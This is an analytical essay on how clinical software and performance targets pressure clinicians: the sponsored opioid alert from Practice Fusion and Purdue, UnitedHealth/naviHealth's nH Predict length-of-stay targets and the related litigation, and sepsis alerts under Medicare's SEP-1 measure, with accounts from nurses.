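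1. A prompt encouraged the clinician to record a pain score.
2. If the patient had chronic pain or repeated scores of at least 4 out of 10, another prompt suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. A final prompt called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, as prominently as physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid or whose pain was not severe. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) explains that the program created a treatment plan at the click of a button.

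The alerts appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019. The company admitted that they led to additional prescriptions and that clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. *Information* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, puts the increase at tens of thousands of prescriptions, but that number does not appear in the admitted facts. Comparing the two groups' rates could overstate the effect, because two of the three prompts depended on patients' pain and clinicians who saw them may have had more patients in pain to begin with. Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be only about one for every 2,300 alerts, but each could put a patient at risk of addiction or overdose.

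According to the charges, the companies also presented a poster about the alert at a public symposium. The poster reported that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. It did not report what doctors had prescribed, and it left out extended-release opioids. Anyone judging the alert by the poster would have thought the alert was helping to reduce opioid use.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored, though Practice Fusion did not admit those claims.

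### What a departure cost protects

The court documents describe no burden on doctors who ignored the pain alert, such as having to write a reason, wait for a reviewer or give up a payment. Any influence the alert had came from drawing attention to pain and listing the drug among apparently reasonable treatments.

Suppose Practice Fusion had preselected an extended-release opioid and sent every other choice to peer review. A doctor who wanted to start with physical therapy would have faced the same two-day wait as the UPMC doctor who wanted a different cancer treatment. The rule applies whenever a doctor departs from the recommendation, and it works equally well whether a careful committee or a marketing department wrote that recommendation.

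Making it harder for doctors to depart from a recommendation is dangerous when the recommendation is wrong for most patients, because most departures are then good ones. A hospital that does this needs to check the recommendation more strictly, since it is weakening doctors' ability to catch mistakes.

ASCO asks for conflicts to be disclosed, but disclosure would have helped only if the companies had been honest. Their contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not promote Purdue's products. A reviewer who didn't know who was paying could still have found the problem by comparing the menu with the CDC guideline.

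The criminal settlement required Practice Fusion to have an independent organization approve any sponsored alert before using it. The outside oversight was to last three years, according to a filing by Practice Fusion's parent company (Veradigm, 2020). The requirement did not cover other vendors or the pathways that hospitals and insurers write for themselves.

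## nH Predict: staff held to an algorithm's predicted length of stay

An oncologist who left Anthem's pathway gave up a monthly payment. Former employees of naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for health insurers, say they could lose their jobs for departing from the predictions of nH Predict. This software estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with past patients rather than applying a committee's fixed rule.

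UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth reviews care for Medicare Advantage plans, both UnitedHealth's own and those of other insurers such as Humana. naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated the software in four articles in 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the articles, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. A lawsuit has since produced sworn testimony from the company.

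### From arrival to the last paid day

STAT watched a naviHealth employee run the software for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The employee typed in the man's diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon and how much help he needed to reach the toilet. Within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days, based on similar patients in a database of 6 million.

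In a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth vice president Allysia Druga said the software also predicts how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, and the risk of a return to hospital. Its data come only from nursing-home stays.

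1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist who works for naviHealth, gets the prediction after the patient arrives.
2. The prediction helps the coordinator choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the nursing home.
3. On that date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records. The coordinator can approve a longer stay but cannot end coverage.
4. If the coordinator cannot establish that the patient meets Medicare's criteria, the case goes to a medical director, who is a physician.
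5. If the medical director decides against the patient, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending and has to leave, pay or appeal.

On paper, then, it is easier to extend a stay than to end one, because a coordinator can extend it alone.

About half of patients will need a longer stay than is typical for similar patients, and the software cannot predict an infection in the second week. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay also reflects whether past patients had family help or could afford to remain. When patients leave early because they run out of money, the software predicts shorter stays for later patients. naviHealth has not published a study of how well the software performs.

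### What a 1% target allows

The strongest evidence of pressure on staff comes from documents. STAT obtained a coordinator's written performance goals for 2023, which called for a variance of "<1% overall" from the predicted length of stay, down from under 3% in 2022. A presentation to a larger group of employees listed the same 1% target and showed coordinators' monthly results. They met the target early in 2023 and missed it in the summer.

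The evidence that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal comes from former employees, who spoke to reporters and not under oath. One of them, an occupational therapist, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth dismissed her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show that missing the length-of-stay target alone was enough for dismissal.

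In 2019, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or use a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling concerned only her coverage, and the target for staff did not yet exist.

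One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. But naviHealth measured the variance across all of a coordinator's patients, so a coordinator could let one patient stay longer if others left early. The table shows the total extra time available if every patient has a predicted stay of 16.6 days.

| Patients | Predicted days in total | Extra time at 3% | Extra time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 12 hours | 4 hours |
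| 10 | 166 | 5.0 days | 1.7 days |
| 27, the caseload of one coordinator STAT met | 448 | 13.4 days | 4.5 days |

A coordinator with 27 patients would exceed the 1% target if one patient needed an extra week, unless others left early. Walter needed at least 21 extra days. Her coordinator would have needed about 127 patients with the same predicted stay to remain within 1%, if the others left on time on average.

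Chance alone would also make coordinators exceed the target often. Suppose the predictions are right on average but individual stays typically differ from them by eight days. A coordinator who makes every decision correctly would still exceed the target about 46% of the time with 27 patients, and about 36% of the time with 300. Eight days is an assumption, but any realistic spread gives a similar result, because 1% is small compared with the normal variation in recovery times.

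The target was probably looser in practice than it appears. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient goes back to hospital quickly or chooses to recover at home. If naviHealth counted these stays at their actual length, a patient who returned to hospital on the third day would free up more than 13 days for other patients, and the relapse would improve the coordinator's figures. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the change from 3% to 1% may have been less drastic than it looks.

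The target counted extra days whether or not the patient needed them. In the threshold model, this penalizes every departure from the prediction, which can deter even a coordinator who is certain that the patient should stay. The target also undid the advantage that naviHealth's formal process gave to longer stays, because approving more days used up the coordinator's allowance, whereas sending the case to a medical director used it up only if the director approved them.

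A naviHealth training document told coordinators what to say if a nurse at the nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to reply, in part, that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, and the document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question makes the prediction the default and leaves the nurse, who has seen the patient, to prove it wrong, though it would be a fair question for a doctor who keeps every patient for a month.

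naviHealth also limited approvals through internal rules that did not involve the software. Until November 2023, these rules barred its reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Reviewers had to send these requests to a physician. Two current or former employees said the physicians usually refused them. naviHealth disputed that account and said it had sent such cases to physicians because they were complex.

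There is a reasonable case for limiting nursing-home stays. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients who could manage at home, where most people prefer to be and the risk of infection is lower. Several former employees told STAT that the prediction of when a patient might be ready to leave was useful for planning. They objected that, after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, staff had to meet the predicted date.

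### Whether the prediction decides anything

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage. It told STAT that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The company said that missing the target led supervisors to look for reasons, and that nobody applied the target to an individual patient. Druga testified that only medical directors refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth does not use the software's reports to refuse it. UnitedHealth Group also agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they refused.

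Even if much of this is true, the prediction could still affect who gets care. It helps set the review date, and the coordinator decides which records to gather and whether to argue for a longer stay. A medical director who never sees the prediction may decide from a file that a coordinator put together with the target in mind. The coordinators' part is important because naviHealth has about 1,500 of them reviewing continued stays and only about 122 medical directors, who also handle other kinds of review.

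Some records suggest a more direct influence. Two days before Walter's insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that physicians had overruled them and ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." These records contradict the company's general description in particular cases, but they don't show how common such cases were.

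A hospital or insurer could test the target's effect by removing it for a random half of its coordinators and leaving the software in place for all of them. If only their patients' stays became longer, the prediction alone would not have been enough to keep stays short. Independent reviewers could then judge whether the extra days had helped the patients.

### The cost of an appeal

Deviating from the prediction has different consequences for patients and their doctors. If they think the patient should stay after coverage ends, they have to appeal, and somebody has to pay for the nursing home in the meantime.

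Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. STAT reports that the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. Soon after those 15 days, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls and lost the first two appeals. Millam stayed until late October, when the bill was almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay all of it. She got the care and the money only because her family could risk a large debt and found a free legal service to help.

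A patient who wins an appeal may soon be refused again. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022. A third refusal came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. A naviHealth spokesperson said a second refusal can be justified, for example when somebody has installed a wheelchair ramp that the patient needed to go home. The company may also disagree with the outside reviewer.

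Appeals also affected the coordinators, because each one typically added several days to a stay, and those days counted against the length-of-stay target. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. A coordinator in that position has a reason to discourage appeals, whatever the company intends. naviHealth said it asked about patients' reasons in order to improve its service.

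Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, fast appeals against the ending of rehabilitation coverage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, according to data from the contractors who decide them. Growth in enrollment accounts for some of the rise. A separate federal database, which mostly covers disputes over prior authorization, recorded nearly 150,000 requests for review in 2022, up 58% from 2020. Neither count includes patients who gave up without appealing.

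The best evidence on refusals themselves comes from the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had heard sworn testimony from Gloria Bent in 2023. The staff's October 2024 report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) relies on that finding. The finding does not show that the software caused the increase, because naviHealth's staff and review procedures arrived at the same time. UnitedHealth Group points out that the Senate report also covers other automated tools.

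### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of decisions

The lawsuit's most widely repeated claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases this on an allegation that appeals or federal judges reverse more than 90% of refusals. Even if that figure is correct, it covers only contested refusals.

Suppose an insurer ends coverage for 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 appeal and 90 win, so the reversal rate is 90%. The insurer made 90 mistakes (9%) if it was right about all 900 patients who did not appeal, and 990 (99%) if it was wrong about all of them. We cannot tell from the appeals alone where the true error rate lies in that range. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all patients. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and they may have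 some of the strongest cases.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a report on insurance plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, whose members are mostly younger, so it is not evidence about Medicare Advantage. If the rate did apply here, only two of the 1,000 patients would appeal, and we could learn almost nothing about the other 998 from their results.

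A reversal may not mean the software's estimate was wrong either. nH Predict estimates a number of days, and a medical director then decides whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria. The estimate could be reasonable and the director's decision wrong, or the patient could have become sicker after the decision. An error rate for the software should also include patients who went home on the predicted day without dispute, but figures on refusals omit them.

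Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would not reliably test the software, because its predictions can affect when patients leave. If an insurer stops paying on day 17, as predicted, and the patient leaves that afternoon, the prediction looks almost perfect even if the patient still needed care. The software therefore appears more accurate when staff follow its target more closely. If naviHealth adds such stays to its database, they could also shorten later predictions. Wrong recommendations can enter training data in a similar way when clinicians cannot easily override them.

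For a fair estimate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of stays, including those that nobody appealed, without seeing the prediction. During the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group offered to produce records for a random sample of patients who might be in the class. Those records could be a starting point, though the company made the offer to limit how many employees it had to identify.

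### What the Lokken case can establish

The families of two patients who had died brought the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

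The case is therefore much narrower than the public argument about it. A jury could decide whether doctors made every decision, as UnitedHealth promised, without deciding whether those decisions were good or whether the software was usually right. No court has yet found that nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was supposed to achieve and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, the work of its internal AI review board, and government investigations of its use of AI in these decisions.

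The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse coverage, but the court called documents about coordinators "directly relevant". It refused a wider request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on employee incentives, but the order granted it in part.

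These records could show whether naviHealth disciplined people for missing the target and whether it had treated staff differently before 2019. The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the software's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about how hard managers pushed staff to follow the prediction than about whether staff should have followed it.

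UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In August the two sides were arguing over the plaintiffs' claim that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the professional review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to argue that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that the company raised this defence too late.

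The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Humana faces a similar class action over its use of naviHealth. Those involved include the family of Susan Hagood, an 80-year-old whose doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital in 2022. Humana paid for a nursing home instead and stopped after about two weeks, STAT reports. Her family appealed and lost. naviHealth has sworn that nH Predict plays no part in decisions about long-term acute care hospitals, so the software may be relevant only to the decision to stop paying for the nursing home. Humana says that only physicians refuse coverage and that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests.

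### Medicare's rule on individual assessment

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told STAT that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay, but may not stop paying because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

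In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a court held that Medicare patients in nursing homes were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the government could not allow blanket rules to replace it. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that naviHealth's targets violated that ruling. naviHealth says its physicians assess each patient individually.

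The rule forbids an insurer to end Walter's coverage simply because day 17 has arrived, but it does less to restrict targets for staff. Because of the 1% limit, a coordinator can decide not to argue for more time before a medical director examines the patient's records and applies Medicare's criteria, as the rule requires. An auditor who reads only the director's decision would see an individual assessment. To detect pressure from the target, the auditor would also need to see the coordinators' performance goals, and could check whether refusals cluster around the predicted dates.

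## Hospital alerts and the nurses who answer them

naviHealth's coordinators worked with a prediction of when a patient would be ready to leave. Hospital nurses get warnings that a patient may be getting dangerously ill, often with a protocol that sets out what to do next. Many of these warnings concern sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis kills many hospital patients and early treatment is critical, so hospitals have good reason to want a fast response. Some sepsis alerts follow fixed rules and others use machine learning.

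### From a risk score to a blood test

Hospitals differ in the details, but an alert usually leads to treatment in about five steps.

1. Software calculates a risk score from the patient's record. qSOFA, a fixed rule, gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A machine-learning model can also pick up trends. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, quotes a nursing leader's example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours, where an ordinary alarm sounds only at the last reading.
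2. When the score passes a threshold, an alert goes to the bedside nurse, a senior nurse or a team that monitors several wards from one place.
3. The nurse examines the patient and contacts someone with the authority to treat. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review of screening done mostly by nurses and without predictive software, found this duty to notify in all 17 of its studies.
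4. The protocol calls for blood tests and, if sepsis still seems likely, antibiotics and fluids. In some hospitals the nurse starts the tests before a doctor has seen the patient.
5. The record stores the time of each test and treatment, and sometimes the response to the alert. Researchers studying TREWS, a machine-learning system, could separate alerts that clinicians confirmed within three hours from those they dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed, according to the AMA.

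Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because it had not taken her patient's leukemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes her account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

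UC Davis told the newspaper that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something blatantly against standards of care. It also said that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

The two accounts conflict on whether the test was compulsory, but in both, a nurse who disagrees has to call a doctor, while one who agrees just draws the blood. If drawing blood takes five minutes and reaching a doctor takes fifteen, following the protocol is quicker even for a nurse who is certain the test is pointless. The hospital's assurance about discipline also makes no difference to a nurse who hasn't heard or doesn't believe it.

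The protocol may have been right despite the negative result. Leukemia weakens the immune system, so a missed infection would be especially dangerous, and a blood test to rule one out is a fairly small burden. Beebe's stronger complaint was that she was given no explanation: "I can't know why. I just have to do it." Without knowing what had set off the alert, she could not tell whether the leukemia explained it.

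### How Medicare's measure hardens the protocol

US hospitals also have an outside reason to keep their sepsis protocols strict. Since 2015, Medicare has had them report how often they complete SEP-1, a bundle of tests and treatments. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) describes what the bundle requires once a patient meets the criteria for severe sepsis.

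- Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. If the patient's blood pressure is low or the lactate is at least 4 mmol/L, they must also give 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a patient who weighs 70 kg.
- Within six hours, they must repeat the lactate test if the first result was above 2. For septic shock, they must also give drugs to raise a blood pressure that stays low, and document a second examination of the patient's circulation.

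The hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies, so a patient who gets everything except the second lactate test counts the same as one who gets nothing. In Rhee's study of four teaching hospitals, a missing repeat test was the recorded reason for 50 of the 255 failures. This scoring penalizes hospitals that are good but not excellent. If staff complete each of six steps for 95% of patients, and the lapses are unrelated, only about 74% of patients receive all six.

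Managers can therefore gain a lot by making routine steps hard to skip. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community teaching hospital that complied with the bundle for 57% of patients and wanted to reach 69%. The hospital first built a sepsis order set, then gave trainee doctors monthly education sheets. Neither was enough, so it made staff complete a paper sepsis form that Medicare did not require.

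A hospital's SEP-1 score now affects its Medicare payments. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) explains that hospitals at first only had to report their results, which Medicare has published since 2018. In fiscal year 2026, SEP-1 joined a program that bases part of hospitals' pay on performance. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from a hospital finance association, reports that Medicare redistributes 2% of basic inpatient payments, or about $1.9 billion, among 2,448 hospitals through that program. SEP-1 is one of six safety measures in an overall score that also covers deaths, patients' experiences and spending, so a hospital would not lose the whole 2% for poor sepsis scores alone.

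MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) lists an achievement threshold of 59.7% for SEP-1 and a benchmark of 84.4%. A hospital below the threshold earns no achievement points but can still earn improvement points. A hospital at the benchmark earns the maximum. To reach the benchmark with six unrelated steps, staff would have to complete each one about 97% of the time.

SEP-1 was still in force in 2026. In May, the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced training on version 5.18a, and HFMA lists the measure for every program year through 2032. From fiscal year 2030, Medicare will also penalize hospitals for high readmission rates after sepsis. The readmission measure prescribes no treatment, so it gives managers less reason than SEP-1 does to insist on a particular dose of fluid.

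### Whether compliance saves lives

In *Patient Advocates Applaud SEP-1’s Adoption into the CMS VBP Program* (2023), Sepsis Alliance welcomed the link between SEP-1 and payment and argued that the measure keeps hospital leaders and clinicians alert to possible sepsis. Nursing Network cites research in which compliance lowered mortality from 27% to 22%. Medical societies opposed the change, citing studies that linked SEP-1 with greater use of broad-spectrum antibiotics.

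The central problem is that patients who get the whole bundle differ from those who do not. A confused patient with no fever and a failing heart is harder to diagnose and treat on time than a feverish patient with an obvious chest infection, and is also more likely to die. To examine this, Rhee and colleagues had clinicians read the charts of 590 patients. Among those whose care complied, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the rest. The table shows how the comparison changed as the researchers allowed for more differences between the patients. A value below 1 means lower odds of death with compliant care.

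| Differences taken into account | Odds of death with compliant care, relative to other care |
|---|---|
| None between patients | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar characteristics | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also the severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also confusion, urgent procedures and other complications | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit disappeared, but the final estimate is imprecise. The true figure could plausibly lie between 0.61 and 1.91, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons of compliant and non-compliant care, but it does not prove that the bundle has no effect.

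Barbash, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes*, avoided this problem by comparing all patients before and after SEP-1 began, as Dana-Farber did with its lung cancer pathway. According to Sharma's summary (2021), *Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes*, adherence to the recommended care improved in the single health system they studied, but mortality did not. Other changes over the same years could have hidden a benefit. Still, the evidence that prompt treatment helps patients with sepsis is much better than the evidence for paying hospitals to complete every SEP-1 item for everyone who meets Medicare's definition.

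### The case for making staff respond

The best evidence in favour of alerts comes from SCREEN, a randomized trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software calculated qSOFA scores for patients on every ward from the start, but hid the alerts from staff at first. Every two months, staff on another five wards, chosen in random order, began to see them. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes this as a comparison of active and masked alerts.

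The trial included 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them with visible alerts (Solomon, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*). After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%. Patients who set off a visible alert were also more likely to have their lactate tested and intravenous fluid ordered, according to HealthDay's article of the same title (2024).

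Some other results were worse with visible alerts, including more emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped, more patients newly needing dialysis, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and resistant infections fell, although *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that screening can increase them by encouraging antibiotic use. The trial ran through the pandemic, when hospitals used some of its wards for COVID-19 patients, so changes in patients and care could have made the comparison less clear, as in the ventilator trial.

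SCREEN compared alerts that staff could see with alerts they could not, and did not vary how hard it was to disagree with an alert. The 15% reduction in deaths would justify a good deal of inconvenience for staff, and it supports showing the alert and expecting somebody to look at the patient. It is not evidence that patients do better when the nurse also needs permission to cancel a test.

Other trials have mostly measured speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients in which an alert also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). In a trial of a machine-learning alert at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics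 within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait there was already short and fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

The results for TREWS look larger but are harder to interpret. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians may respond fastest when the diagnosis is clear, a problem that also undermined the early findings on SEP-1.

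The response a hospital should require to an alert also depends on how often the alert is wrong. The same review reports an independent test of Epic's widely used sepsis model, which caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, the model would find 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and set off about 242 false alarms. If a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, that is about 37 minutes of fruitless checking for every patient found, which seems reasonable. If each one takes half an hour of blood tests, phone calls and paperwork, the total rises to about 3.7 hours, which is time taken from the nurse's other patients. The staff may also have already suspected sepsis in some of the 33 patients.

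The earlier threshold formula gives a similar answer. When an alert is right 12% of the time and the nurse knows nothing else about the patient, acting on it is worthwhile only if missing sepsis is more than about seven times as harmful as acting needlessly. Examining the patient easily meets that standard, and a blood test probably does. Two litres of fluid may not, particularly for someone whose kidneys cannot get rid of it. A hospital could therefore require an examination after every alert and leave treatment decisions to the staff who examined the patient.

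According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model and that a second version performs better. But Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

### What nurses report

In August 2026, the market-research firm Black Book polled 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, only 38% felt safe overriding the AI, and 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

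Even in a random sample of this size, each figure could be off by about seven points either way, and a market-research poll may attract nurses with strong opinions. The questions covered scheduling and note-writing software as well as clinical alerts. The poll is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

Some other answers in the poll suggest that monitoring could distort care and hospital records. Of the nurses polled, 52% said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that staff catch before it harms anyone. Managers who judge an alert by compliance data and incident reports could then think it is improving when nurses are hiding its problems.

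Wells and Park (2026) drew on focus groups and workshops with nurses for *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. Their opening account of a nurse's shift is a composite, and focus groups cannot show how many nurses have had such experiences. They closely examined only three products, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, and excluded long-standing scores based on fixed rules, so their criticisms do not extend to a simple score like the one in SCREEN.

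National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, argues that AI sets off false alarms and misses things that nurses would notice. The union wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of relying on software to make up for shortages, but it does not reject the technology outright, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. The union therefore has an interest in the argument, as hospitals have an interest in software that saves labour.

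Disputes at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, show how closely AI and staffing are connected. CBS News' *Thousands of Kaiser Permanente workers across California go on strike* describes a January 2026 strike, which about 31,000 workers were expected to join, as a conflict over staffing and pay. AI was central to a one-day strike in March by a union of about 2,400 mental health therapists, who wanted contract limits on AI and objected to an app that let patients screen themselves. About 23,000 nurses joined in sympathy, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. Kaiser called the union's claims about technology replacing jobs a "false narrative" and said that AI does not replace human assessment or make care decisions.

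Call-center nurses at Kaiser raised a complaint closer to the one about naviHealth's targets. In July, they said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety (Johnson, 2026, *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*). Kaiser nurses picketed over staffing and AI protections on 1 September (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). Call-time monitoring was still in dispute during contract talks a week later (Twenter, 2026, *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times*). A time limit is not a treatment recommendation, but nurses who fear exceeding it have a reason to ask callers fewer questions.

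Contracts can give nurses a way to object to a tool before a hospital introduces it, rather than one patient at a time. Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used her contract to request a formal discussion before UC Davis tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. She says that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients before the device did. UC Davis decided against adopting it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Nurses' unions have also sponsored bills.

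### The same objection from a nurse and from a doctor

Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. Because of a sepsis alert, the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

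In an earlier account, the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids. In both versions the doctor changed the treatment by giving an order. Hart had reached much the same conclusion, but he could only disobey an instruction and hope that somebody senior would agree. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that AI supports but does not supersede its staff's judgment.

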